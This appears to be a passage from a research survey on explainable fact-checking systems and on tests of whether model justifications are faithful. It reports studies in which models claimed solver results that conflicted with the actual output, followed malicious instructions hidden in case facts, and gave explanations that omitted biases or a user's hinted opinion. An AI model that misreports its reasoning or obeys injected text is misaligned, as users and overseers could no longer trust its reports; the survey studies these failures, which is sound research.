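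| Forward entailment | *x* ⊂ *y* | "professional association football club" | "soccer team" |
| Reverse entailment | *x* ⊃ *y* | "novel" | "The Trial" |
| Negation | *x* ∩ *y* = ∅ and *x* ∪ *y* = *U* | "is not a short story" | "is a short story" |
| Alternation | *x* ∩ *y* = ∅ and *x* ∪ *y* ≠ *U* | "is a novel" | "is a short story" |
| Cover | *x* ∩ *y* ≠ ∅ and *x* ∪ *y* = *U* | "fiction" | "not a novel" |
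| Independence | all other cases | "attracting" | "feeds" |

Forward entailment supports a claim, as when a professional football club is claimed to be a soccer team. Reverse entailment leaves the claim unproven, since knowing that a book is a novel does not establish that it is *The Trial*. Negation and alternation both rule out the claim's phrase. Under negation, one of the two phrases must be true, whereas under alternation both can be false, as with a poem, which is neither a novel nor a short story. Cover is so rare that ProoFVer replaces it with independence.

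### Writing a proof and running it

A proof is a list of steps, each with a phrase from the claim, a phrase from the evidence and an operator. BART, a language model that turns one text into another, writes the list. At each step, it can only copy the next words of the claim and then words from the evidence, before choosing an operator. It continues until it has used the whole claim, so it can't skip an awkward word or invent a quotation. The evidence phrases may come from several sentences, and a special marker shows where nothing in the evidence matches the claim's phrase.

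The verdict comes from a finite automaton, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. The states are the three verdicts. The automaton starts at "supported" and reads the operators from left to right:

- At "supported", equivalence and forward entailment change nothing. Negation and alternation lead to "refuted", and reverse entailment and independence lead to "not enough evidence".
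- At "refuted", equivalence changes nothing. A negation leads back to "supported", and another alternation leads to "not enough evidence".
- No operator leads out of "not enough evidence".

In the paper's main example, the claim calls a work a short story and the evidence calls it a novel:

| Phrases | Operator | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two phrases with the same meaning | equivalence | supported |
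| "short story" and "novel" | alternation | refuted |
| Two names for the same entity | equivalence | refuted |

The verdict is "refuted", and a reader can repeat the calculation by hand. Changing the middle operator to equivalence would change the verdict to "supported". With free text, researchers have to test whether changing the reasons would change the verdict.

FEVER contains no proofs to learn from, so Krishna and colleagues generated them. A program matched phrases in about 145,000 training claims with phrases in the evidence and assigned operators using lists of paraphrases, a dictionary and a knowledge graph. Where operators were missing, it kept only the sequences that led the automaton to the correct verdict. This usually left two candidates, and records of how FEVER's annotators had altered each sentence helped to choose between them. When the researchers picked a candidate arbitrarily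 instead, accuracy fell from about 80% to 58%, so reaching the correct verdict was evidently a poor guide to whether a proof was correct.

### How well ProoFVer did

In 2021, ProoFVer had the highest accuracy on the FEVER leaderboard, at 79.5% compared with 79.2% for an ordinary neural system, so writing proofs had not made it less accurate.

ProoFVer had its largest lead on counterfactual claims, which come from the rebalanced version of FEVER in which the claim alone gives no clue to the verdict. It got 81.70% right, 13.21 points more than the next system. The lead almost disappeared after both systems had trained on similar claims (85.88% against 85.45%). But that training lowered the other system's accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims by over 9 points, and ProoFVer's by less than 3.

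ProoFVer was also less easily distracted. Superfluous evidence changed its verdict on 5.73% of claims, compared with 9.36% for the best competitor.

To test whether people could follow the proofs, the researchers replaced the operators with plain English and asked 15 people to predict the system's verdicts. They were right 81.67% of the time with proofs and 69.44% with the retrieved evidence alone. Some of this gain may have come from having less to read, because the proofs came with only the sentences they quoted, while the other condition showed all five retrieved sentences. Proofs hardly helped with verdicts of "not enough evidence" (66.67% against 65%). The participants were researchers and data scientists, and the study did not test whether they could judge if a verdict was correct.

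Some errors came from natural logic itself. One claim was that the series *Psych* is neither a drama nor a comedy. It is both, but ProoFVer marked one negation for "neither" and another for "nor", the two cancelled out, and the automaton returned "supported". Another claim was that the song "Hot Right Now" is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh. The evidence confirmed that the song is his, but ProoFVer again returned "supported", and it assigned the same operators when the word "mistakenly" was removed. In both cases, a reader could find the faulty step in the proof.

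### Right verdicts from wrong operators

The verdict follows from the proof, but a neural network generated the proof, which does not explain why the network assigned a given operator. Aly, Strong and Vlachos (2023), in *QA-NatVer*, had people check individual operators in proofs for 20 claims. Only 63.4% of ProoFVer's operators were correct. In one proof, ProoFVer failed to mark "Highway" and "Highway" as equivalent but still reached the right verdict. Over a larger set of identical phrases, it assigned the wrong operator 16.3% of the time.

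Aly and colleagues suspect that ProoFVer learned shortcuts from its noisy training proofs. If so, the network may predict the verdict from the claim and evidence as a whole and then generate operators that lead to it. The automaton would still compute the verdict from the proof alone, but the proof would rationalise a prediction the network had already made.

In QA-NatVer, a language model answers yes-or-no questions about one pair of phrases at a time, such as whether "was born" is a paraphrase of "Born". Because the model is given only the two phrases, it can't choose an operator to suit the overall verdict. People judged 87.8% of the system's operators correct.

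Short phrases can hide the relation, however. In one example, the system could match "was incapable" with "She also wrote four" and "of writing" with "books", but the contradiction appears only when it joins the pieces. QA-NatVer therefore builds proofs from many different divisions of the claim and displays the one with the highest score,

score(*P*) = *s*<sub>p</sub> + *s*<sub>v</sub>.

Here *s*<sub>p</sub> is the average probability of the operators in proof *P*, and *s*<sub>v</sub> is the probability the model assigns to *P*'s verdict given the whole claim and all the evidence. Including *s*<sub>v</sub> reintroduces an unexplained judgement, because a proof with a higher *s*<sub>p</sub> can lose to one with a higher *s*<sub>v</sub>. Leaving out *s*<sub>v</sub> changed which proofs won and reduced accuracy from 64.0% to 60.3%.

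QA-NatVer's main advantage is that it needs very little training data. With 32 annotated claims and a stronger language model, it reached 70.3% on FEVER. ProoFVer reached 36.2% with the same 32 claims and 78.5% with its full training set.

Strong, Aly and Vlachos (2024), in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*, used no training proofs. Their system, Zero-NatVer, prompts the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to divide the claim, match the phrases and answer the questions. The table gives accuracy on claims about climate, science and public health, and on HOVER claims that need several documents.

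| Method | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PubHealth | HOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProoFVer, trained on 145,000 FEVER claims | 43.4 | 49.2 | 61.2 | 57.9 |
| QA-NatVer, trained on 64 FEVER claims | 47.4 | 56.7 | 61.8 | 63.5 |
| Zero-NatVer | 51.1 | 58.3 | 70.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3 giving a verdict directly | 58.6 | 57.0 | 78.2 | 57.0 |

Zero-NatVer averaged 59.9%, about three points below the same model without a proof. The model is old and small by current standards, so the gap might be larger or smaller with a newer one.

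One of its examples also shows that the proof can omit a decisive step. The claim is that *Oliver Twist* was published before *The Pickwick Papers*, and the evidence dates them to 1837 and 1836. The model writes a comment on each pair of phrases it matches, and here it wrote that *Oliver Twist* came later. A program searches the comments for signals of support or refutation and uses them to limit the choice of operators. The model therefore compares the dates in the comment, but the proof contains only the phrases and the operator. Removing these signals lowered average accuracy by 6.8 points.

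### Programs as explanations

An explanation can also be a short program. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, introduced ProgramFC, in which the language model Codex turns a claim into steps for other models to carry out. For the claim that both James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were born in Canada, the program does the following:

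1. Verify that Cameron was born in Canada.
2. Find out who directed *Interstellar*.
3. Verify that this person was born in Canada.
4. Return "true" only if both verifications succeeded.

Another language model, Flan-T5, answers the question and verifies the simple claims, and ordinary logic combines the results. On HOVER, with the correct evidence supplied, the F-scores were:

| Method | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
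|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 judging the whole claim | 73.7 | 65.7 | 58.1 |
| One program | 74.1 | 66.1 | 65.7 |
| Majority vote of five programs | 75.7 | 68.5 | 66.8 |

Splitting the claim helped most when the chain was long. When the system had to search Wikipedia itself, the vote of five scored 70.3, 63.4 and 57.7. The method took four to five times as long as predicting the verdict directly. PGR later applied the same idea to knowledge graphs.

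A program shows how the answers to each step combine into a verdict, but not how the model reached those answers. Pan and colleagues also ran ProgramFC without evidence, so Flan-T5 had to answer from memory. It did little better than chance, but a reader who saw only the program could not have told whether the answers came from evidence or memory. With five programs, the verdict also depends on their vote, so a single program is only part of the explanation.

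The program itself may be wrong. Among 100 incorrect verdicts on four-hop claims, 77 came from a faulty program, compared with 29 of 100 for two-hop claims. One claim was that the ghost town of Emery is near a certain city. The program ran without an error, but it looked up a city near Emery and then checked whether that city was near the one in the claim, which is a different statement.

### Checking figures with a solver

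The approach works best on numerical claims. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks answers to questions about company accounts. A language model proposes which figures and which formula the question needs. A program then takes the figures from XBRL, the machine-readable data in company filings, and accepts the formula only if the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions supplies it. The system makes these choices without using the answer under test, so it can't shape the check to fit that answer.

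Z3, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, makes the decision. The conditions are

*x*<sub>i</sub> = *m*<sub>i</sub> for every figure, *v* = *f*(*x*), and |*v* − *a*| ≤ τ,

where *m*<sub>i</sub> is a figure from the filing, *f* is the formula, *a* is the answer, and τ allows for rounding. Apple's operating expenses for 2025 were 34,550 for research and 27,601 for sales and administration, in millions of dollars, so *v* is 62,151. An answer of 62,151 passes. The previous year's total, 57,467, would fail, and the solver could list the conditions that conflict. If VeriFin can't establish a figure or a formula, it abstains.

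Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on 600 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 92 of them incorrectly. VeriFin accepted none of those answers, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and all 92. Kekatos and colleagues report that VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, but 600 was the total number of questions. VeriFin also accepted no answer known to be wrong in the other combinations of six answering models and three datasets.

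But VeriFin also rejected 46 of Haiku's correct answers and abstained on 7 questions. On the two other datasets, it abstained on 18% to 51% of questions, depending on the dataset and model. The main test also suited VeriFin, because Hall and colleagues built the 600 questions from calculations declared in the filings, which VeriFin uses as one of its sources for formulas. *FinVerify* (2026), which tests a later checker on some of the same answers, warns of "false assurance" because accepting a figure is not the same as auditing it.

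### Valid proofs of the wrong claim

Some of VeriFin's false rejections came from setting up the wrong problem. In one case, it checked a correct answer for 2025 using valid arithmetic on figures for 2026. When the answer is a number, such a mistake will usually cause a rejection, because a wrong check is unlikely to produce the same figure as a wrong answer. It could still cause a false acceptance if the answering model had picked the same wrong year. True-or-false claims are much less protected against false acceptance, because a mistranslation can easily make a false claim come out true.

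Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, used confidentiality agreements to measure how much goes wrong when models translate text into logic. Models had to decide whether a clause entails a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. The study compared three methods: answering directly, reasoning over the model's own logical translation, and passing that translation to the Z3 solver. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 48% of the time.

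| Model | Direct | Model reasons over its translation | Z3 runs the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Z3 was less accurate than the model's own reasoning in every case, although its conclusions always followed from the formulas. The translations into formulas often left out an assumption that people make without noticing. For example, one clause limits the use of information to the purpose for which it was disclosed. This does not strictly entail that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure.

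In the middle column, the prompt told the models to run the solver, Z3, but they sometimes reported a conclusion that conflicted with Z3's output, without carrying out the logic. Wang and colleagues found this in all five models and call it "scope laundering". An interface that displayed the formulas beside such a verdict would look the same as one that was faithful by construction.

Ordinary claims often leave out much of what a formula needs. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of a claim that unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025. Before any proof can start, someone has to decide which population and measure the claim refers to, which dates to compare, and which revision of the statistics to use. A fall from 5% to 4.5% is a drop of 10% but only half a percentage point, so the choice of measure could decide the verdict. Kekatos and colleagues found no formal procedure for making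 such choices in the works they reviewed.

### Sound but misleading

Even a correct translation and a valid proof can leave readers with an unsupported impression, as in the tariff example from Chan and colleagues. Conditionals can have the same effect. If tariffs on France will rise whatever happens, it follows that they will rise if interest rates do not fall, but many readers will infer that a fall in interest rates would prevent the increase.

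Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list what readers are likely to infer from a claim and checking each inference with logic. The claim's score would be the share of inferences that hold. This could catch misleading claims that pass a formal proof, but the score would depend on the model's unexplained choice of inferences, and they do not test the idea. Kekatos and colleagues agree that formal methods can miss misleading claims, though they think this is less of a problem for arithmetic.

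### No agreed standard for a justification

A further difficulty is deciding what a correct justification would be. Kekatos and colleagues found that systems routinely produce justifications, but that the field has no stated criterion for when one is correct. They propose

*E*<sub>used</sub> ⊨ *J*,

meaning that the evidence the system actually consulted must entail the justification *J*. This is a strict form of groundedness, with the added requirement that the evidence be what the system used. They know of no system that checks it, and they found no general method for doing so.

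They credit ProoFVer with meeting this standard by construction, which seems too generous. ProoFVer quotes only real evidence, but each operator is also a statement about what that evidence means. If a proof marks two phrases as equivalent when they are not, the evidence does not entail that step. *QA-NatVer* reports that more than a third of the operators checked were wrong, and the automaton does not check whether an operator is correct.

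## Testing whether a justification reflects what the model relied on

Most systems produce a verdict and a written justification rather than computing the verdict from a proof, so researchers have to test whether the stated reasons led to the verdict. They do this by changing the evidence, the claim or the justification and observing what happens to the rest of the output.

| Test | What researchers do | What a failure means | What a pass means |
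|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence removal | Delete the evidence the model cited and request a new verdict | The verdict stays, so the model could reach it without that evidence | The verdict becomes "not enough evidence", so it depends on the evidence being there, though perhaps not on its content |
| Claim only | Supply the claim without evidence | The verdict is usually right, so memory or quirks in the dataset can produce it | Accuracy is near chance, so correct verdicts given with evidence probably come from the evidence |
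| Insertion | Add a word that changes the verdict | The justification omits the word | The justification includes the word, though it may simply repeat the whole claim |
| Correlation | Add many words and compare how far each one shifts the verdict with whether the justification mentions it | Mentions are unrelated to the shifts | The justification tends to mention the words that mattered, though it may misdescribe their role |
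| Corruption | Replace the justification with a faulty one and have the model give a verdict from it | The verdict stays, so the model is not using the text | The verdict changes, so the text can influence it |
| Prediction | Show an observer the justification and have them predict the model's answers in similar cases | Predictions do not improve | Predictions improve, so the justification carries information about how the model decides |

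*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness from causal faithfulness. A justification is explanatorily faithful if it describes how the model decided, even if the model wrote it after reaching the verdict. Causal faithfulness also requires the verdict to depend on the justification, so the model has to write the justification before the verdict. Only the corruption test measures that dependence.

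### Removing the cited evidence

A justification that cites a sentence implies that the sentence mattered, so the obvious check is to delete it. One deletion may not be enough, because a document can state the same fact twice. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* therefore repeats the step. If the model cites the sentences *E*<sub>r</sub> from the set *S*<sub>r</sub> in one round, the next round uses

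*S*<sub>r+1</sub> = *S*<sub>r</sub> \ *E*<sub>r</sub>,

which is the same set without the cited sentences. A model that depends on its evidence should soon switch to "not enough evidence".

The main score, immediate sensitivity, is 1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>/*a*<sub>0</sub>, where *a*<sub>0</sub> is the model's accuracy before the first removal and *a*<sub>1</sub> is its accuracy afterwards. If a model judges 80 of 100 claims correctly and still gives the correct verdict on 48 of those 80 after losing the sentences it cited, its sensitivity is 0.4. The study found that off-the-shelf models kept returning "supported" or "refuted" for some claims however many rounds it ran, and concluded that they relied more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence. Another of its scores is less useful because it subtracts the average accuracy over all the later rounds from 1 without allowing for the starting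 accuracy, so a model that was wrong about everything would get a perfect score.

It is sometimes legitimate for a verdict to stay the same after evidence is removed. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, gives the example of a model that identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. If someone edits out the headlights, the model can still call it a car, as long as its new explanation does not mention headlights. Similarly, if several sentences support a claim and one is removed, the model can keep its verdict as long as its new explanation does not cite the missing sentence.

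Removing evidence also fails to detect a model that takes its verdict from memory but returns it only when some sentence seems to match the claim. Altering the evidence would expose this, as with the changed championship date in the Lou Seal example. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) used GPT-4o to help write such alterations. One of them, for a claim about a US military operation in the Middle East, moved a campaign of strikes from Yemen to Oman and from 2025 to 2026. Three annotators audited 100 altered items and found that the new evidence fitted its intended label in 88% of them, so some apparent model failures in a test like this will come from evidence that doesn't fit its label.

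A related experiment found that models' legal verdicts depended little on the source they cited. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of each case fixed, replaced the statute or precedent cited in the verdict with an unrelated one, and tracked the verdict as it formed in the model's internal state. The swap affected verdicts far less than a malicious instruction hidden in the case facts, which the models followed 73.3% to 96.4% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that citing a legal authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it.

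Telling a model not to use its memory does not solve the problem. Pavlíček and colleagues told their single models, "Do not fill gaps with memorized world knowledge," but their 9-billion-parameter model still gave verdicts on some claims after they withheld the right evidence.

### Giving the claim alone

In the best-known result of this kind, *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) trained BERT on the claims in the FEVER dataset, without the evidence, and it labelled 61.7% of claims correctly. A year earlier, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had introduced the dataset in *FEVER* with an older system that labelled 50.91% correctly, regardless of whether it had found the right evidence.

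Many labels could be predicted from the wording of the claims. Annotators had often made a true sentence false by negating it, so 83% of the uses of "did not" in the training data were in claims labelled "refuted", as were 90% of the uses of "yet to". World knowledge seems to have mattered less, since a simpler model scored 57.3% when it started with word representations learned from other text and 54.1% when it started with random ones.

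The rebalanced version of FEVER removes these clues. The researchers took, for example, the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and wrote a second claim that he is American, with invented evidence to support it. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives four items, in which every claim is supported once and refuted once. A model that ignored the evidence would get half right. The leading FEVER system's accuracy fell from 81.8% on ordinary claims to 58.7% on these.

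Models that have not trained on FEVER are less likely to have learned its telltale phrases, but newer models know many more facts. In February 2026, *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* reported claim-only results for five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It used three datasets other than FEVER, all of them older than the models, with two labels each:

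| Dataset | Accuracy, claim only | Accuracy with the correct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HOVER | 0.53–0.64 | 0.61–0.65 |
| FEVEROUS | 0.61–0.64 | 0.76–0.82 |
| Climate-FEVER | 0.72–0.83 | 0.79–0.85 |

The Climate-FEVER scores are less impressive than they look. The paper's more detailed figures imply that about 72% of those claims had the same label, so always giving that label would match the weakest model. The small gain on HOVER is also ambiguous. The models may not have needed the evidence, but an accuracy of 0.65 when given all of it suggests that they often failed to combine it.

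How the evidence is presented also affects accuracy. When the researchers placed the Climate-FEVER evidence four fifths of the way through filler text from Wikipedia's article on the llama, one 8-billion-parameter model scored between 0.33 and 0.47, compared with 0.79 when it had no evidence. Comparing accuracy with and without evidence therefore measures both what a model already knows and how well it reads a long prompt.

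The earlier finding holds less strongly for current models, which can still judge many claims without evidence but do much better on some datasets than on others. On the real-world claims in AVeriTeC, GPT-4o without evidence did worse than a program that always returned "refuted".

### Inserting a word that changes the verdict

The tests so far concern the evidence. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) tested the explanation itself. They searched for a word that changed the model's answer when inserted into the input, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned that word.

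One of their datasets, e-SNLI, resembles claim verification, with one sentence as the evidence and another as the claim. In one example, the evidence describes a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the claim is "A tall person in a suit." The model labelled this neutral because "Not all men are tall." When "blue" was inserted before "suit", the model reasonably switched to contradiction, but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which makes no sense and leaves out the colour.

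They found such a failure for 31% to 59% of examples, depending on the dataset and the model. They warn against treating this as an overall rate of unfaithfulness, because the test examines only answers that an insertion has changed and the rate depends on how extensively the researchers search. They made up to 16 attempts per example with each of two ways of choosing words, and more attempts would probably have uncovered more failures. The models were also small by current standards. Some explanations that fail the test may even be faithful, because the new word could have drawn the model's attention to another part of the input that then decided the answer.

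A second test in the same paper builds a new input from the explanation. One model's explanation for a neutral label was that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", the model predicted that the first sentence entailed the second, so its stated reasons were not enough to reproduce the neutral label.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) points out that one version of the insertion score can hide failures because it counts every unchanged answer as a pass. If five of 100 insertions change the answer and the explanations mention none of those five, the score is still 0.95. The paper therefore also reports how often explanations mention the insertions that changed the answer, which would be 0% in this example.

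### Correlating mentions with the size of the change

An explanation that repeats the entire input always passes the insertion test, since it is bound to contain the inserted word. It would be no help to a reader who wanted to know which words mattered. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel and colleagues therefore ask whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. Their Correlational Counterfactual Test also replaces the yes-or-no question of whether the answer changed with a measure of how far it moved:

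*d* = ½ Σ<sub>v</sub> |*P*(*v*) − *Q*(*v*)|,

where *P*(*v*) and *Q*(*v*) are the probabilities the model gives to verdict *v* before and after the insertion. Suppose the model first gives 0.9 to "supported" and 0.1 to "refuted". After the insertion, it gives 0.1 to "supported", 0.7 to "refuted" and 0.2 to "not enough evidence". The differences are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so *d* is 0.8.

The score is the correlation between *d* and *m*, where *m* is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it does not:

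CCT = Σ(*d*<sub>i</sub> − *d̄*)(*m*<sub>i</sub> − *m̄*) / √(Σ(*d*<sub>i</sub> − *d̄*)² · Σ(*m*<sub>i</sub> − *m̄*)²).

The bars mark averages over all the insertions. A small example with three models and four insertions, the first two of which change the verdict, shows how this differs from the insertion test:

| Insertion | *d* | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | mentions it | mentions it | mentions it |
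| 2 | 0.6 | mentions it | – | mentions it |
| 3 | 0.2 | – | mentions it | mentions it |
| 4 | 0.0 | – | – | mentions it |
| Insertion test | | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Correlation | | 0.95 | 0.32 | none |

Models A and C do equally well on the insertion test, but model C mentions everything, so its mentions carry no information.

This happened with Llama 2. On a set of common-sense questions, its explanations omitted 24% of the insertions that changed an answer, compared with 29% on e-SNLI. But the correlation was much lower for the common-sense questions, at 0.08 compared with 0.41 for e-SNLI, because the explanations repeated much of the question and so mentioned almost any word. Having the model explain before it answered did not reliably help, since it lowered the correlation on these two datasets and raised it on a third.

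In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) simplified the test by recording only whether the answer changed. This version doesn't need probabilities, which companies often withhold, and it accounted for 92% of the variation in the original score. Across 75 models, larger ones gave more faithful explanations.

They also found that both versions have a weakness, because the score depends on how often insertions change the answer. If a model mentions 80% of the words that change its answer and 20% of those that don't, their formula gives it 0.60 when half of the insertions change the answer, but only 0.31 when one in 20 does. Two studies that use different insertions can therefore give the same model quite different scores. Another measure in the paper avoids this by combining the two rates of mention directly, using both concise and comprehensive explanations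 from the model.

None of these scores measures how the explanation uses the word, so an illogical explanation that included the right words would score well.

### What models leave unsaid

The omissions can be hard to anticipate. In one of the 2025 examples, the evidence describes an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and the claim is that the man is outdoors. A 72-billion-parameter model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. This sounds reasonable, but it doesn't account for the changed answer, because the man was also sweeping in the original evidence.

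Other omissions have more serious consequences. Siegel and colleagues describe another team's work on hiring, loan approval and university admissions, which compared a model's decisions on paired versions of a case. In eight leading models, the team found influences that the explanations left out, including gender, race, religion, fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing.

Models' explanations also tend to omit the influence of a user's opinion. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) added hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" to questions. Before any special training, the two models they tested seldom mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Users often reveal what they believe when they ask a system to verify a claim, so the same could easily happen there, though this experiment did not use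 fact-checking data.

### Corrupting the justification

Devasier ran the most detailed experiment of this kind on claim verification, using the diffusion language model LLaDA-8B. The model starts with 64 blank positions, about 48 for the justification, and at each step fills the one where it is most confident. It received AVeriTeC claims with the annotators' questions and answers, and labelled each claim "true" or "false".

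The model may settle on its verdict before its justification because the verdict is one word with two options, which is easier to predict confidently than the wording of a sentence.

Devasier delayed the verdict until the model had filled a set share of the other positions. Waiting until 25% were filled made almost no difference to accuracy, since the first positions mostly hold formatting. Most of the loss came between 25% and 75%, with accuracy falling to 79.2% at 50% and 73.8% at 75%. At 90% it was 71.9%. The model's leading candidate for the verdict was often correct early on and changed as the justification grew.

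Next, Devasier filled in the wrong verdict and had the model write the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification still supported the correct verdict. In the other 56%, it supported the wrong one, through faulty reasoning (37%), invented facts (13%) or other means (6%). One claim was that the United Nations had removed Jammu and Kashmir from a list of unresolved disputes. According to the evidence, the territory had never been on the Security Council's agenda, which the model treated as confirmation that it had been removed.

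In the last step, the model received these corrupted justifications, without telltale words such as "true" and "refuted", and filled in only the verdict. It was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when it received justifications written by AVeriTeC's annotators.

The findings that the verdict comes first and that it depends on the text are compatible because they describe different conditions. In ordinary use, the verdict is in place before the model has written most of the justification, so those later words can't have produced it. When an experimenter supplies the justification first, the model uses it as it does anything else in its context. The corruption test therefore shows that the text can sway the verdict when it comes first, but not that it did so in a normal run.

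The fall to 57.3% may also partly reflect a tendency to call claims false, rather than the influence of bad reasons. The model was right on 73.4% of the refuted claims but only 17.2% of the supported ones. Its verdict matched 85.6% of the justifications that argued for "refuted" and 26.6% of those that argued for "supported". Devasier suggests that words such as "hoax" still point to a verdict after the masking, while "confirmed" becomes ambiguous, and that the model then defaults to calling claims false.

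These percentages imply that about 71% of the claims were refuted, so always answering "false" would have been about as accurate as the model was with the longest delay. The percentages can't be based on all 500 claims in the development set, as the paper states, because each claim would then count for 0.2 points, and no number of correct answers would give 71.9%. Devasier probably left out the claims with other labels.

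The experiment covered only one model, supplied the correct evidence and used very short texts. Longer texts tended to state the verdict, which would have spoiled the measurements. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, sorted the justifications into categories. The results may not apply to models that reason at length or to claims that need several steps.

Other models can learn to disregard their own reasoning. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained small models on questions with correct answers but deliberately wrong reasoning. When asked where else a man had worked while at a certain university, one of these models cited a fact about an air force college and then gave the correct answer, a history museum. Even among models trained on correct reasoning, correct reasoning led to a correct answer on only 28% of test problems. Whether the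 reasoning text influences the answer therefore seems to depend a good deal on training.

### Citations attached after the answer

A citation implies only that the answer came from the cited source, which is a narrower claim than a justification makes. Wallat and colleagues found that this claim was false for up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan measured much lower rates in 2026, from 3% to 15%, but the two studies are hard to compare. The earlier study used a model with 104 billion parameters, while the later one used a model with 7 billion. The earlier study also counted only answers that repeated the planted words, and it had no control condition.

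As a control, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage without the planted words, since it might have cited the passage anyway. In their main test, this rate is zero by design, because they plant words only in passages that the model did not cite for that statement.

In another version, the researchers planted words in passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Because they had selected passages that were already cited, the answers cited them 100% of the time without the planted words. With the planted words, the rate was 79% to 90%. This rate mostly reflects how the researchers chose the passages, so taken alone it would overstate how common post-rationalisation is.

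Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model by rewarding correct answers. Two cited sources about as reliably as the original model, and the third was slightly worse. The study was large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement. The lack of a large improvement is expected because the reward does not depend on the citation.

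However, a moved citation does not prove that the model produced the original answer from memory. Once the cartoon summary contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the", it slightly supports the answer, and a model that checked every passage might cite it for that reason. The test does show that a few matching words can determine a citation.

### Predicting the model's other answers

An explanation could also show its worth by helping people anticipate what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make this the basis of their test. An observer sees a question, the model's answer to it and a second question that differs slightly, and predicts the model's answer to the second. The observer does this once without the model's explanation and once with it. If *A*<sub>0</sub> and *A*<sub>1</sub> are the shares of correct predictions without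 and with the explanation, the score is

(*A*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>0</sub>),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Going from 80% to 86% correct would score 0.30, because the explanation removed 6 of the 20 points of error.

The study covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Five language models acted as observers, at least three of which were also among the 18. The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The questions in each pair differed in at most two details, such as a patient's age. Every model's explanations improved the observers' predictions, removing between 11.0% and 36.5% of the possible error.

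The researchers had other models explain the same answers, because any sensible explanation might help by reminding the observer that, say, older patients are more likely to have heart disease. A model's own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers infer that models have some access to information about themselves that an outside model lacks.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers into predicting wrongly. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

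Hidden preferences like the one this example suggests did not account for most of the misleading cases. In predictions of income, explanations were misleading more often when the pair differed in education or occupation, but no more often than usual when it differed in sex, race or age. The researchers think models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts.

None of the seven datasets involves checking claims against evidence. In the *Interstellar* example, an observer could predict from the justification that the model would return "supported" if the retrieved sentence gave 1960 as Nolan's birth year. That prediction would be wrong if the model answered from memory. But most observers would make the same prediction without reading the justification, so in simple cases the test might show little gain from reading it, even if it were faithful.

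A related method is to ask the model to edit the input so that its own answer changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tried this with ten models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* and found that larger models succeeded far more often. When the models first had to identify the reasons for their answer, their edits agreed better with the evidence that people had marked as important but changed the answer less often, so the explanations that looked more human were less faithful.

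### Do these tests suit self-explanations?

In July 2026, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argued in *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing tests are unsuitable for explanations that language models give of their own answers. The tests rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020, and Herrewijnen and colleagues think all three fail.

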